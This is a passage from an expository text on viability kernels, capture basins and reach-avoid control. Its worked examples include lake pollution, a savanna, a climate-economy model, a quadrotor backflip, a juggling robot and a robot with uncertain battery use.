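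An obstacle does not always prevent a continuous rule from stabilising a system from everywhere. *Constrained Stabilization on the n-Sphere* (2019) considers systems that move on a sphere, as the direction of a telescope does. If we remove one forbidden zone from a sphere, we can flatten the rest into a plane, so a continuous rule can work from everywhere, but this is impossible with two forbidden zones. Some systems have no stabilising continuous rule even without obstacles. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* discusses a standard example, Brockett's nonholonomic integrator, whose equations of motion rule one out.

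Engineers can avoid the obstruction by giving up continuity. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2019), in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, switch between a controller that steers the vehicle toward the target and one that steers it around the obstacle. The switching has hysteresis, which keeps the vehicle from alternating between controllers at a boundary. They prove that the vehicle reaches the target from every permitted starting point and never enters the obstacle. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) instead keeps the control rule smooth and adds random motion, which makes the target stable in a probabilistic sense.

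The capture basin is the same whichever method the engineer chooses, because the successful controls from neighbouring starts need not be similar.

### Resilience with and without attractors

The ecologist C. S. Holling introduced an influential idea of resilience in 1973. Martin describes it as emphasising the boundary of a stability domain and events far from equilibrium, rather than how fast a system returns to equilibrium. In *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, De Lara (2017) points out that Holling's paper contains no equations and suggests that the most likely formal version of Holling's idea is convergence to an attractor in a system that nobody controls.

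This view has the advantage of requiring only the dynamics. For a given input, a lake has the same attractors whether or not anyone wants clear water or can change the input. An ecologist can therefore study the lake's resilience without first choosing a goal.

The view also leads to simple measures, and *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) lists several, including the width of a basin and the distance from an equilibrium to the threshold at the basin's edge. In the hysteretic lake, this distance is about 0.85 at L = 0.2 but only 0.11 at L = 0.5. The drop shows that the lower equilibrium is in danger before it disappears at L = 0.51.

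Attractor-based methods can also handle repeated disturbances. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) models a lake that receives sudden pulses of nutrients separated by periods of undisturbed recovery, and finds which combinations of pulse size and frequency push the lake into the turbid basin. Martin's calculation covers only a single jump followed by undisturbed recovery, and Martin acknowledges that disturbances in real ecosystems are seldom so isolated.

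Martin, Deffuant and Calabrese object that a basin of attraction is defined only for a fixed management policy. Analysts can compare the basins for several policies, but there are generally too many possible policies to be sure of finding a good one. An analyst who looks at the basin for one policy may conclude that a system is lost when another policy would save it, as with the lake at P = 1.2.

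Their other main objection is that the desirable states may not include an attractor. In their savanna model, s is the amount of grass and γ is the grazing pressure:

s′ = s(0.15 + 1.2s − 3s² − γ)

If γ is constant, every equilibrium with s between 0 and 0.2 is unstable. A manager who wants to keep s between 0.1 and 0.18, to make full use of the grass, cannot do so reliably with constant grazing pressure, because the smallest disturbance sends the grass away from equilibrium. But if the manager can change γ by up to 0.02 per unit of time, the viability kernel is not empty. The manager can keep the grass in the desired range by increasing grazing when the grass grows and reducing it when the grass shrinks. Martin, Deffuant and Calabrese also compute a resilience basin for this range, although the range contains no attractor.

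They add that the usual measures assign a single number to a whole basin, although a system near the edge recovers more slowly than one near the attractor. Martin's definition assigns a value to each state.

For managed systems, these objections seem decisive. The viability approach includes the basin of attraction as a special case, and a manager can use it to work out what to do as well as whether recovery is possible. But it also requires someone to decide which states are acceptable, which controls are available and how to measure the cost of a violation. Martin calls the two cost functions for the lake arbitrary, and shows that two states can be equally resilient under one but not the other. If nobody can act on a lake and nobody has set a goal for it, the viability approach adds little to Holling's view.

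Constant random disturbances complicate both approaches. They may move a lake back and forth between basins, as Mathias, Deffuant and Brias (2024) note in *From tipping point to tipping set*, which makes it unclear what counts as a switch from one to the other. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* adapts the viability definition to systems with random changes.

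De Lara proposes a more general definition that covers both approaches. It specifies which whole paths count as a recovery, instead of which states are acceptable. For example, it could require that a lake become turbid at most twice. We can express this requirement with a capture basin only if we add to the state a count of how many times the lake has become turbid, as we added a budget for the cart.

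## Desirable states and safe refuges: a conflict in environmental management

A manager who brings a polluted lake back into the viability kernel may have to keep adjusting the input from farms forever. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, look for safer states, from which a system stays within its limits even if management stops. They classify each state by whether a manager can reach such a refuge from it, and whether the system must break its limits on the way.

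### Shelters, glades and lakes

The *default dynamics* describe what the system does when nobody intervenes, and the *managed dynamics* describe what it can do under the permitted interventions. Here we call the constraint set K the *desirable region*, and X again contains all states.

The *shelter* is the set of states from which the default dynamics keep the system in K forever. This set, written Viab₀(K), is the viability kernel of K when the default is the only permitted control. A *glade* consists of states outside the shelter from which the manager can reach the shelter without leaving K, so management is necessary only until the system gets there.

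The phosphorus model has both a shelter and a glade. If the default is to leave the farm input L unchanged, the shelter in the hysteretic case is the viability niche, where L is at most 0.396. A state with P = 0.2 and L = 0.5 belongs to a glade, because the manager can reach the shelter by cutting L for just over a year and can then stop. Every state in the viability kernel for this case is in the shelter or a glade, so the manager can always reach safety without breaking the limits.

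The conflict arises in what Heitzig and colleagues call a *lake*, after their metaphor of a boat on a river system. There, the manager can keep the system in K for ever only by continuing to manage it, and can bring it to the shelter only by leaving K for a time. In a *backwater*, the manager can keep the system in K for ever but cannot bring it to the shelter at all.

We can find the lake by computing the capture basin of the shelter twice, first with K as the constraint set and then with X. The second basin contains the first. The states it adds are those from which every route to the shelter leaves K, and the lake is the part of them that also belongs to the viability kernel:

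Lake = Viab(K) ∩ ( Capt(X, Shelter) \ Capt(K, Shelter) )

The other added states pose no such dilemma, because from them the system must spend time outside K whatever the manager does. The full classification has nine classes.

| Class | What is possible from there | As a set |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | staying in K without management | Viab₀(K) |
| Glade | reaching the shelter within K | Capt(K, Shelter) \ Shelter |
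| Lake | staying in K by management, or reaching the shelter through states outside K | see above |
| Backwater | staying in K by management only | Viab(K) \ Capt(X, Shelter) |
| Rest of the upstream | reaching the shelter, with unavoidable time outside K | Capt(X, Shelter) \ Viab(K) |
| Rest of the downstream | reaching a backwater but not the shelter, with unavoidable time outside K | Capt(X, Viab(K)) \ (Capt(X, Shelter) ∪ Viab(K)) |
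| Eddy | returning to K again and again, but never staying | see below |
| Abyss | visiting K a limited number of times | all remaining states |
| Trench | never reaching K | X \ Capt(X, K) |

The first six classes together make up the resilience basin, Capt(X, Viab(K)). If no management is possible, glades and lakes are empty.

An eddy has a part inside K and a part outside it, and each part lies in the capture basin of the other. In *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) find the eddies by starting with all states outside the resilience basin. They repeatedly delete the states from which the system cannot reach the other part, until there are none left to delete. Like the kernel algorithm for the robot, this shrinks a set to its greatest fixed point.

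In their original definitions, Heitzig and colleagues count a target as reached if the system can get arbitrarily close to it, and they require that very small disturbances on the way cannot put it out of reach. Kittel and colleagues instead use ordinary capture basins, which require arrival in finite time, because these are easier to compute. They expect the difference to matter little in practice.

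### Two plants on one field

Heitzig and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with an invented example in which two types of plant compete for a field. Each makes the soil more suitable for itself, and type 2 is more productive. The state consists of the shares of the field they cover, x₁ and x₂. To secure a minimum harvest, K contains only states in which x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.65.

By default, farmers harvest both types at a rate of 0.2. If only type 1 is present, it settles at a cover of 0.52, where √x₁ − x₁ equals the harvest rate. This cover is outside K. Type 2 alone settles at 0.79, which is in the shelter.

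A manager whose field is mostly type 1 has two options. The first is to halve the harvest rate to 0.1, which raises the cover of type 1 to 0.79, but this cover falls back to 0.52 if the restriction ever lapses. The second is to protect type 2 and harvest type 1 at 0.4 until type 2 takes over. The field then reaches the shelter, but during the transition the soil suits neither type and total cover drops below 0.65.

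If the constraint set is X, the shelter's capture basin contains every field with any type 2 on it. Using K instead removes the fields dominated by type 1 from the basin. The lake consists of the removed fields that the manager can keep above 0.65.

The lake exists only because of where the limit is set. If we lower the limit to 0.45, type 1 at 0.52 becomes acceptable without management, and the lake turns into a second shelter. A manager might still prefer the more productive plant, but would no longer have to choose between safety and staying within the limits.

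### A climate and an economy

Kittel and colleagues compute the classes for a small model of the world's climate and economy. It has three state variables:

- A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in gigatonnes (GtC).
- Y is world output, in trillions of dollars a year.
- S is knowledge about renewable energy, measured by past production in trillions of gigajoules.

With their parameter values, and time in years, the equations are

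A′ = 0.145 Γ Y − A/50

Y′ = (0.03 − 0.0000857 A) Y

S′ = (1 − Γ) Y/147 − S/50

Γ = 1 / (1 + (S/σ)²), with σ = 4

Γ is the share of energy that comes from fossil fuels. Burning them adds carbon to the atmosphere, and oceans, plants and soil remove it. Output grows by 3% a year minus climate damage, which cancels growth at A = 350. Producers of renewable energy learn by doing, but this knowledge also decays. Renewables become cheaper as S rises, and supply half of all energy when S reaches σ.

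The first of two policies, *low growth*, reduces the basic growth rate from 3% to 1.5%. The second, *energy transition*, uses taxes or subsidies to halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, which lowers σ to 2.83. In K, A is below 345 (a carbon dioxide concentration of about 450 parts per million) and Y is above 40 (the world's output in 2000). The current state, estimated from data for around 2015, is A = 240, Y = 70 and S = 0.5.

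Without either policy, carbon passes the limit after about 22 years. The economy then tends towards a fossil-fuelled steady state with A = 350, Y = 48.4 and S = 0, just outside K. The model's other attractor has unlimited growth, ever more knowledge about renewables and no excess carbon. The shelter consists of states in K from which the economy tends towards this second attractor without either policy, because renewables are already cheap enough.

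In the backwater, neither policy can make renewables competitive, but the manager can keep a fossil economy within the limits. A steady state of this kind needs a basic growth rate between about 2.5% and 2.95%. Applying low growth for a fifth of the time gives an average rate of 2.7% and a steady state at A = 315 and Y = 43.5.

To compute the regions on a finite grid, Kittel and colleagues rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1, with the current value in the middle. K fills about 38% of the rescaled space. They also rescale time so that the system moves at a nearly constant speed, which leaves the classes unchanged because capture basins have no deadline. The glade is only a thin layer next to the shelter, but it grows considerably if the energy transition policy is stronger. The backwater shrinks as the lowest growth rate that the low-growth policy can achieve rises, and eddies replace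 it when that rate exceeds about 2.95%. These volumes depend on the rescaling, so they do not measure how likely the world is to be in a given class.

Kittel and colleagues place the current state in a *time-limited* lake, where the system cannot stay forever. If the manager keeps using low growth to stay in K, the system eventually drifts into the backwater. At the current state, renewable production adds about 0.007 to knowledge, S, each year, while 0.010 decays. With the energy transition policy, production adds 0.014, so knowledge grows.

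Integrating the equations shows what is at stake. The first two courses of action in the table are the two sides of the dilemma, and the third avoids it.

| Course from the current state | Highest A (limit 345) | Lowest Y (limit 40) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy transition alone | about 393, with about 40 years above the limit | 70 | shelter |
| Low growth for 40 years, then for a fifth of the time | about 330 | about 43 | management for ever |
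| Both for 35 years, then energy transition alone | about 330 | about 49 | shelter |

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, found routes of the third kind by training a program through trial and error on the same model. At each step, the program could use neither policy, either one, or both. Its successful routes begin with both policies and later rely mainly on the energy transition. If renewable knowledge is too low when this shift happens, the economy ends up in the backwater.

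A route within the limits shows that the current state is in a glade. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, the revised version of the 2017 paper, acknowledges this result and says that its own classification depends on the grid's resolution. Its method approximates a capture basin from the inside, so a coarse grid can miss some of the basin's states.

The permitted controls may also matter. The paper's formal list includes each policy alone, but not both together. A manager can switch between them quickly, but then neither acts at full strength. If each runs half the time, carbon passes the limit after about 28 years, and S has hardly risen by then. The current state may therefore be in a lake if the manager has to alternate between the policies, but in a glade if the manager can combine them.

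### A temporary breach or permanent effort

The model, the controls and K together determine the class of each state, but choosing K requires a judgment. Kittel and colleagues take their carbon limit from the upper end of a range of 350 to 450 parts per million. With a limit from the lower end, the current state would already be outside K and could not be in a lake. Heitzig and colleagues treat the Earth as outside the desirable region, because it has probably crossed the proposed boundaries for climate and for the integrity of the biosphere.

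For a manager in a lake, they draw on several paradigms of sustainability from the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber. A manager who wants above all to avoid the worst would head for the shelter, while one who values stability might stay in the lake. A third paradigm, which favours keeping options open for future generations, does not determine which option is better. The classification provides no basis for choosing between the paradigms.

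A numerical score can settle the question without anyone noticing. One of the scores that Strnad and colleagues used gives a point for each step within the limits. It rates the shelter and the backwater equally, and the program ended up in either. Their other score rewards distance from the limits, and with enough training the program always went to the shelter. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) uses the same model and adds a penalty for every policy in force, so permanent effort lowers the score, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty.

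The charge should also reflect the risk that management fails. Heitzig and colleagues discuss cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which might keep temperatures acceptable at a lower short-term cost than cutting emissions. But if a crisis or technical failure interrupted it, the planet would warm very rapidly. The classification shows that a lake needs permanent management, but not how likely that management is to last.

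A breach has its own risks. Restoring real lakes after algae have taken over is costly, according to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of abrupt changes in natural and social systems. Managers may have to change the food web, remove or treat the sediment and alter the water level. According to the review, these difficulties have led to precautionary limits on nutrients. A model that leaves out such damage makes a temporary breach look safer than it is.

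*Towards an environmental balance for nature* (2026) also separates what is possible from what is worth choosing. It first identifies the regions in which an environment can persist, with and without human action, then selects a sustainable region among them according to explicit values, including how much maintenance is acceptable. This maintenance criterion addresses the same problem as the lake dilemma, although the paper does not use the classes above.

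The judgement also depends on who is made worse off. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* acknowledges that total output does not show how income is distributed. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid energy transition might temporarily reduce welfare in poorer countries, so the people who live through the breach may not be those who benefit most from the shelter. The model also has a single decision-maker, a limitation that *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) addresses by introducing several agents. A state could be in a glade for a world government but not for countries that fail to coordinate.

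Finally, the classification compares only two constraint sets, K, which permits no breach, and X, which permits a breach of any size or length. We could also compute capture basins for sets in between. If the carbon limit were 400 GtC instead of 345 on the way to the shelter, the energy transition alone would succeed from the current state. A time budget like the one for the airliner would also limit the length of the breach. The energy transition alone would need a budget of about 40 years. A decision-maker could then weigh permanent management against a breach of known size and length, instead of an unspecified period outside K.

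## A quadrotor's backflip: reaching a goal through a chain of capture basins

A quadrotor is a small helicopter with four rotors. Its propellers can push in only one direction, so if the motors run while the vehicle is upside down, they drive it towards the ground. A backflip therefore needs a phase in which the motors are off and nobody can steer. In *Design of guaranteed safe maneuvers using reachable sets*, Gillula, Huang and colleagues (2010) planned such a flip at Stanford by computing a capture basin for each phase.

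### Impulse, drift and recovery

In the first phase, the *impulse*, the motors set the vehicle rotating. In the *drift*, it turns freely and falls under gravity. In the *recovery*, the motors stop the rotation and bring the vehicle back to a hover.

Gillula and colleagues split the state into two parts. The angle and rate of rotation determine whether the vehicle can complete each phase, and the vertical motion determines whether it stays safe. The split keeps the grids small, and a laptop computed the rotational sets in a few minutes at most.

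Testing the target and the limits separately can give the wrong answer, as with the cart parked behind a gate. But the calculations here assume a particular controller in each phase, so the same flight has to pass both tests. They therefore leave out any starting state from which only another controller would succeed.

The computation begins with the recovery phase's target and finds its capture basin, the states from which the vehicle reaches that target in a set time despite any disturbance within the assumed bounds. The drift's target lies inside this basin, and the impulse's target lies inside the drift's basin. Switching phases changes what the motors do but not the vehicle's angle or speed, so we can compare the end of one phase directly with the start of the next.

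The vehicle then performed the flip. Gillula and colleagues plotted three test flights over the computed basins. In all three, the rotation stayed inside the basins, and both switches happened inside the intended targets.

### The flip in round numbers

A simplified flip shows how the targets arise, using numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from the Stanford vehicle. The motors can speed up or slow down the rotation by up to 720°/s². They must be off while the vehicle turns from 90° to 270°, and the rotation must stop by the time the vehicle is upright again at 360°. This drift with the motors off may last at most 0.6 seconds. A vehicle that starts the drift with no vertical speed falls about 1.8 m in that time.

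At 270°, the vehicle has 90° left to stop, so it can be turning at up to √(2 × 720 × 90) = 360°/s. Its rate does not change during the drift in calm air, and half a turn in 0.6 seconds requires at least 300°/s. The vehicle must therefore be turning at between 300 and 360°/s when the impulse ends at 90°. From a hover, a steady acceleration between 500 and 720°/s² achieves this.

Gusts narrow these targets. If they can change the rate of rotation by up to 40°/s every second, the guaranteed braking is only 680°/s², and the rotation may speed up or slow down while the vehicle drifts.

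| Phase | Angle turned | Required rate at the end, calm air | Required rate at the end, with gusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 0° to 90° | 300 to 360°/s | 312 to 329°/s |
| Drift | 90° to 270° | at most 360°/s | at most 350°/s |
| Recovery | 270° to 360° | 0 | 0 |

No single phase could complete the flip from a hover. The motors must be off beyond 90°, and a hovering vehicle that switches them off falls without turning.

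### When a chain adds something

Suppose phase i has its own dynamics, constraint set Kᵢ and target Cᵢ, and write Captᵢ for capture basins under those dynamics. The rule of composition is that each phase must end inside the capture basin of the next:

Cᵢ ⊂ Captᵢ₊₁(Kᵢ₊₁, Cᵢ₊₁)

If this holds for every phase but the last, the system can reach the final target from any start in the first basin. To make the first basin as large as possible, we let each Cᵢ be the entire part of the next basin that lies in Kᵢ.

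If the dynamics and the limits stay the same, the chain adds nothing, because

Capt(K, Capt(K, C)) = Capt(K, C)

This is half of the double fixed-point property from the boat's river, which *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems* calls "bilateral". It holds because an evolution that reaches the basin while staying in K can continue from there to C without leaving K. It applies to basins without a deadline. With a deadline, two chained 10-second phases can reach everything that one 20-second phase can, which is more than either 10-second phase can reach alone.

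A canal lock shows how changing the limits can make a target reachable. When only the lower gate is open, a boat can move between the lower canal and the chamber, and when only the upper gate is open, it can move between the chamber and the upper canal. Neither setting alone lets a boat travel from the lower canal to the upper one, but using them in sequence does, because the chamber belongs to both constraint sets. In the backflip, the dynamics change as well as the limits.

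### Juggling a ball over a beam

Engineers used such chains long before the backflip. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, built them for a robot arm with a flat paddle. Someone throws a ping-pong ball to the robot, which has to bring it to rest at a chosen place on the paddle. A thin beam crosses the workspace. The paddle can pass under the beam and the ball can pass over it, but neither may touch it. The robot therefore can't carry the ball across and has to bat it over the beam.

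No single controller could do all this, so Burridge and colleagues used several, each of which draws the ball towards its own goal from a limited domain of attraction. They say that one controller *prepares* another if the goal of the first lies in the domain of the second. They work backwards from the controller for the final task, adding the controllers that prepare it, then the controllers that prepare those, and so on. They trace this *backchaining* to work on robot assembly by Lozano-Pérez, Mason and Taylor in 1984. They compare each controller to a funnel that empties into the next.

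At each moment, the robot checks which controllers' domains contain the ball's current state and uses the one nearest the end of the chain. It doesn't follow a stored plan, so if someone knocks the ball back, an earlier controller takes over, and if the ball jumps ahead, the robot skips the controllers in between.

To keep the ball away from obstacles, the method needs *safe domains*, from which the controller brings the ball to its goal without hitting anything. These are the basins of attraction with limits, B_K(A), from the lake example. Nobody had an exact formula for them, so Burridge and colleagues looked for ellipsoids that the simulated ball would not leave. The final chain had 11 controllers and 14 ellipsoids. Its last three steps were juggling the ball at the right place, catching it to remove its vertical energy, and holding it on the paddle. The catching step is needed because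 juggling does not prepare holding, since a juggled ball still has too much energy.

### Places to pass through

In a chain of attractors, each intermediate goal is a state where the system can remain or a motion it can repeat. The paddle can keep juggling the ball at one spot until the next controller can take over. In the first set of trials, successful runs took 17.6 seconds on average. The robot spent 9.8 of those seconds juggling next to the beam, until the ball entered the small set of states from which the robot could bat it across.

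The quadrotor can't wait like this. At the end of the impulse, it is tilted and turning fast, and no setting of the motors would keep it in that state. Like the boat at its dock, it only has to pass through its target. Replacing attraction with capture therefore allows chains whose intermediate goals are states the system can't stay in, but it makes timing more important, because a quadrotor that misses the window at 90° can't try again a moment later as the juggler can.

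Burridge and colleagues' robot already relies partly on capture. It switches to the next controller as soon as the ball enters that controller's domain, often well before the ball settles at the current goal. In one typical run, the ball overshot two controllers completely. Attraction guarantees that the ball will enter the next domain, but any other way of getting it there would also work.

### Letting the computation choose the order

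Gillula and colleagues fixed the order of the phases in advance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* instead treats the current phase, or *mode*, as part of the state. The whole chain then has a single capture basin in this larger system, and the computation finds the best order of modes.

Each mode i has its own dynamics and operating region. Inside the region, the controller may switch to certain other modes, and outside it, the system must switch. A switch to mode j may also change the continuous state from x to Rᵢⱼ(x), as when a timer returns to zero. The method computes one value function per mode, all at the same time, working backwards from the deadline. After each small time step it applies the correction

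Vᵢ(x) = min{ Wᵢ(x), lowest Vⱼ(Rᵢⱼ(x)) among the permitted switches }

where Wᵢ(x) is the ordinary reach-avoid value of continuing in mode i. Outside the operating region, continuing is impossible, so only the second term remains. If the environment chooses the forced switch instead of the controller, the method takes the highest value among those switches instead of the lowest.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, as is usual for grid methods, and also grows linearly with the time horizon and quadratically with the number of modes. No algorithm can compute the exact sets for all hybrid systems, so the results are approximations on a grid.

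One example is a simulated jumping robot with a mass of 1 kg and legs 0.5 m long. It can push against the ground with up to 30 newtons in each direction, but it has no control in the air, just as the quadrotor has none while it drifts. It must get past obstacles taller than its legs and reach a goal within 2 seconds, which it does in 1.8 seconds. The slices of the basin for standing and for flying meet exactly where the robot leaves the ground, so it takes off in a state from which it can still reach the goal.

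In another simulation, a spacecraft must dock with a satellite within 780 seconds and avoid obstacles on the way. Its thrusters fire for 60 seconds at a time and must then cool for 300, so it can make at most three burns. If it starts with high radial velocity, its best route is to coast for a while and then burn only once.

The third example is a real four-legged robot on a course with weave poles, a slope, a low overhang and slippery ground. It has a mode for each type of obstacle, such as crawling under the overhang. The planner uses a simplified model with four continuous variables and a grid of 980,000 points. Computing the basin took about seven hours, but looking up a decision during a run took about a millisecond. The robot completed ten runs with each of two walking controllers without a collision, although people pushed and held it.

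### Disturbances outside the model

The guarantee for a chain holds only if every phase behaves as its model assumes, and an error in one phase can put the system outside the next basin. Burridge and colleagues write that "all theoretical guarantees are subject to operating assumptions", and their robot failed in 11 of 60 trials even with the chain that their theory supports. It lost five balls on the way over the beam and six between catching and holding.

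They then added controllers with larger domains, which they could not prove safe, to recover balls that strayed from the proven domains. They also made the robot more cautious about when to start a catch. The success rate rose to 57 out of 60. The unproven controllers helped because the real ball sometimes left sets that the simulated ball never left. In a third set of trials, with much wilder throws, the robot succeeded in only 23 of 60, mostly because the paddle could not reach the ball in time, whereas the model treated the paddle as always being in the commanded position.

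The four-legged robot's planner is designed for disturbances that change the robot's velocity by at most 0.5 m/s. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* compares it in simulation with three planners that plan only a short way ahead, using 100 runs for each planner at each level of disturbance. The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision among those that reached the goal.

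| Planner | Looks ahead | No disturbance | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reach-avoid | 90 s | 100 | 99 | 81 |
| Repeated replanning | 2.5 s | 99 | 84 | 48 |
| Replanning with an extra safety condition | 2.5 s | 100 | 90 | 44 |
| Random sampling of plans | 0.4 s | 2 | 17 | 15 |

The reach-avoid planner does best at 0.4 m/s, but nearly a fifth of its successful arrivals involve a collision, even though the added disturbance is nominally below the 0.5 m/s bound. According to the paper, differences between the simplified model and the walking robot also count toward that bound, so the total can exceed it. The bound therefore has to cover model errors as well as wind and pushes. The collisions were shallow, averaging about 5 cm deep, which is half the grid spacing.

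The backflip flights are weaker evidence about the bounds. If the rotation had left a basin despite correct control, at least one assumption would have been wrong. This did not happen in the three plotted flights, but the basins allow for the worst disturbances within the bounds, which three flights are unlikely to encounter. Even a manoeuvre that fails half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. The flights show that the model was good enough on those occasions, but not how often a gust would exceed its bounds.

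Assuming stronger disturbances makes the guarantee more reliable but shrinks every basin in the chain. In the simplified flip, allowing for gusts of up to 40°/s² leaves a window of 17°/s at the end of the impulse. Allowing for 55°/s² leaves no window, so no flip is guaranteed to work, even if gusts that strong and always in the worst direction almost never occur.

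## The robot with uncertain energy use: reaching the target with a given probability

If we know how likely each disturbance is, we can compute the probability of success instead of requiring a worst-case guarantee. The example of the robot in the five-cell corridor is again small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose each step that used one unit of charge now uses two with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps. Staying in cell 0 still fills the battery. The robot measures its charge after each step and must reach cell 4 with at least one unit left.

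### Turning back after a costly step

With a capacity of B = 5, a full battery lasts for the four moves only if each uses one unit. A robot that sets off and never turns back therefore succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561.

The robot can do better by turning back early enough. If the first move uses two units, the robot is in cell 1 with three units, too few to reach cell 4. It can still return to the charger, even if that move also uses two units, and start again. The robot can therefore recover from a first move that uses two units, and its probability of success rises to 0.9³ = 0.729. It cannot recover if the second move is the one that uses two units, because it is then in cell 2 with two units and can reach neither end of the corridor.

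| Capacity B | Never turning back | Best policy | Success for every sequence of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | no |
| 6 | 0.9477 | 0.972 | no |
| 7 | 0.9963 | 0.999 | no |
| 8 | 0.9999 | 1 | no |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | yes |

With B = 8, the robot succeeds with probability 1, but success is not guaranteed. It turns back whenever the first move is costly and continues after a cheap one, when it has enough charge for three costly moves. If every first move were costly, it would go back and forth forever, but this has probability 0. Guaranteeing success even in that case requires B = 9, which is enough for four costly moves with one unit left over. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues combine both kinds of uncertainty in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, where they look for the highest probability of success that a controller can secure against an adversary.

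### An equation with too many solutions

In a deterministic system, reachability is a yes/no question, as Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008) put it. Here the answer for each state x is a number V(x), the highest *reach-avoid probability* that any policy achieves from x. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, which may depend on the time, the past and chance. V is 1 in the target and 0 outside K. At every other state, it satisfies

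V(x) = max over moves of the expected value of V at the next state

Let v be the value on the charger with B = 5 and a full battery. If the robot sets off and the first move is cheap, it can carry on, with a success probability of 0.729, or return to the charger. If the first move is costly, it has to return. This gives

v = 0.9 × max{0.729, v} + 0.1 × v

The true value, 0.729, solves this equation, but so does every number between 0.729 and 1. For example, v = 0.9 gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. These extra solutions exist because the robot can always return to the charger, so it can put off the trip for ever while the equation still includes the probability of a later success.

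To find the right solution, we start with V = 1 in the target and V = 0 everywhere else, and apply the recursion repeatedly. After n rounds, V is the highest probability of success within n steps. On the charger, V is 0.6561 after four rounds, 0.7217 after seven and 0.7283 after ten, and it approaches 0.729 from below. The limit of V is the least solution of the recursion, as the capture basin is the least fixed point in the deterministic case.

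If we instead start with V = 1 on all of K, the value on the charger stays at 1. The recursion then computes the probability that the robot stays within the limits either forever or until it reaches the charger. This probability corresponds to the viability kernel with target.

Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* that the usual algorithm for *stochastic shortest paths*, which minimizes the expected cost of getting to a goal, can fail on reach-avoid problems. These problems attach no cost to moving, so going round in circles adds nothing to the total.

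### Reaching the target by a deadline, or at it

A deadline of T steps removes the ambiguity, because the recursion starts from known values at the deadline. Summers and Lygeros (2010) develop this theory in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* for systems that move in steps and mix continuous and discrete states. They apply it to examples from fisheries and finance.

Write 1_A(x) for the function that is 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. In their first version of the problem, a run x₀, x₁, …, x_T gets the score

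Σ over j from 0 to T of [ 1_C(xⱼ) × Π over i < j of 1_{K \ C}(xᵢ) ]

The term for j is 1 only if the system first reaches the target at step j and has stayed within the limits until then. At most one term can be 1, so the sum is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Its expected value is therefore the reach-avoid probability.

In the second version, the system must be in the target at the deadline itself, and the score is a single product. The difference matters for the robot with B = 5, because it reaches cell 4 with one unit of charge and cannot wait there. It can succeed only if it leaves the charger exactly four steps before the deadline, so its best probability is 0.6561 for every deadline of four steps or more.

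Deadlines also make the best move depend on the time left, so the recursion gives a separate rule for each step. Suppose B = 6 and a high-energy first move has left the robot in cell 1 with four units. Carrying on succeeds with probability 0.729. Going back, recharging and trying again takes six steps and succeeds with probability at least 0.9477. The robot should turn back if at least six steps remain, and carry on if only three, four or five remain.

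For continuous states, the recursion normally needs a grid. Kariotoglou and colleagues replace it with a *linear program*, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. They seek the lowest function that, at every state and for every control, is at least the expected value at the next step. If they restrict the search to combinations of a few chosen functions, the result is an upper bound on the true probability. It can prove that a starting state falls short of a required probability, but not that it meets one. Their practical method checks only a random sample of the constraints, so the upper bound itself holds only with a certain probability.

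### Sets for every threshold

The table shows V for B = 5 without a deadline.

| Charge | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.972 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For a threshold p, the *probabilistic reach-avoid set* contains the states where V(x) > p. It has 21 states for p = 0, 20 for p = 0.7, 13 for p = 0.8, 11 for p = 0.95 and 9 for p = 0.99. Raising p can only remove states, but it removes them unevenly. Seven states drop out together at p = 0.729, including all those in cell 0.

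The 21 states for p = 0 are exactly the capture basin of the original robot, because reaching the target has a positive probability even if it requires every step to use little energy. A similar connection holds for a deterministic system whose controller picks its moves at random. *Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) shows that some choice of controls succeeds exactly when random controls succeed with positive probability. The paper uses this to adapt tests for stochastic systems to deterministic ones.

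Computing V once gives the sets for every threshold, and a policy that achieves V meets each threshold from every state in its set. Other policies can usually meet a given threshold too. With B = 6 and p = 0.9, a robot starting on the charger meets the threshold whether or not it turns back after a high-energy first move, but only the policy that turns back achieves V.

### A swimmer above a waterfall

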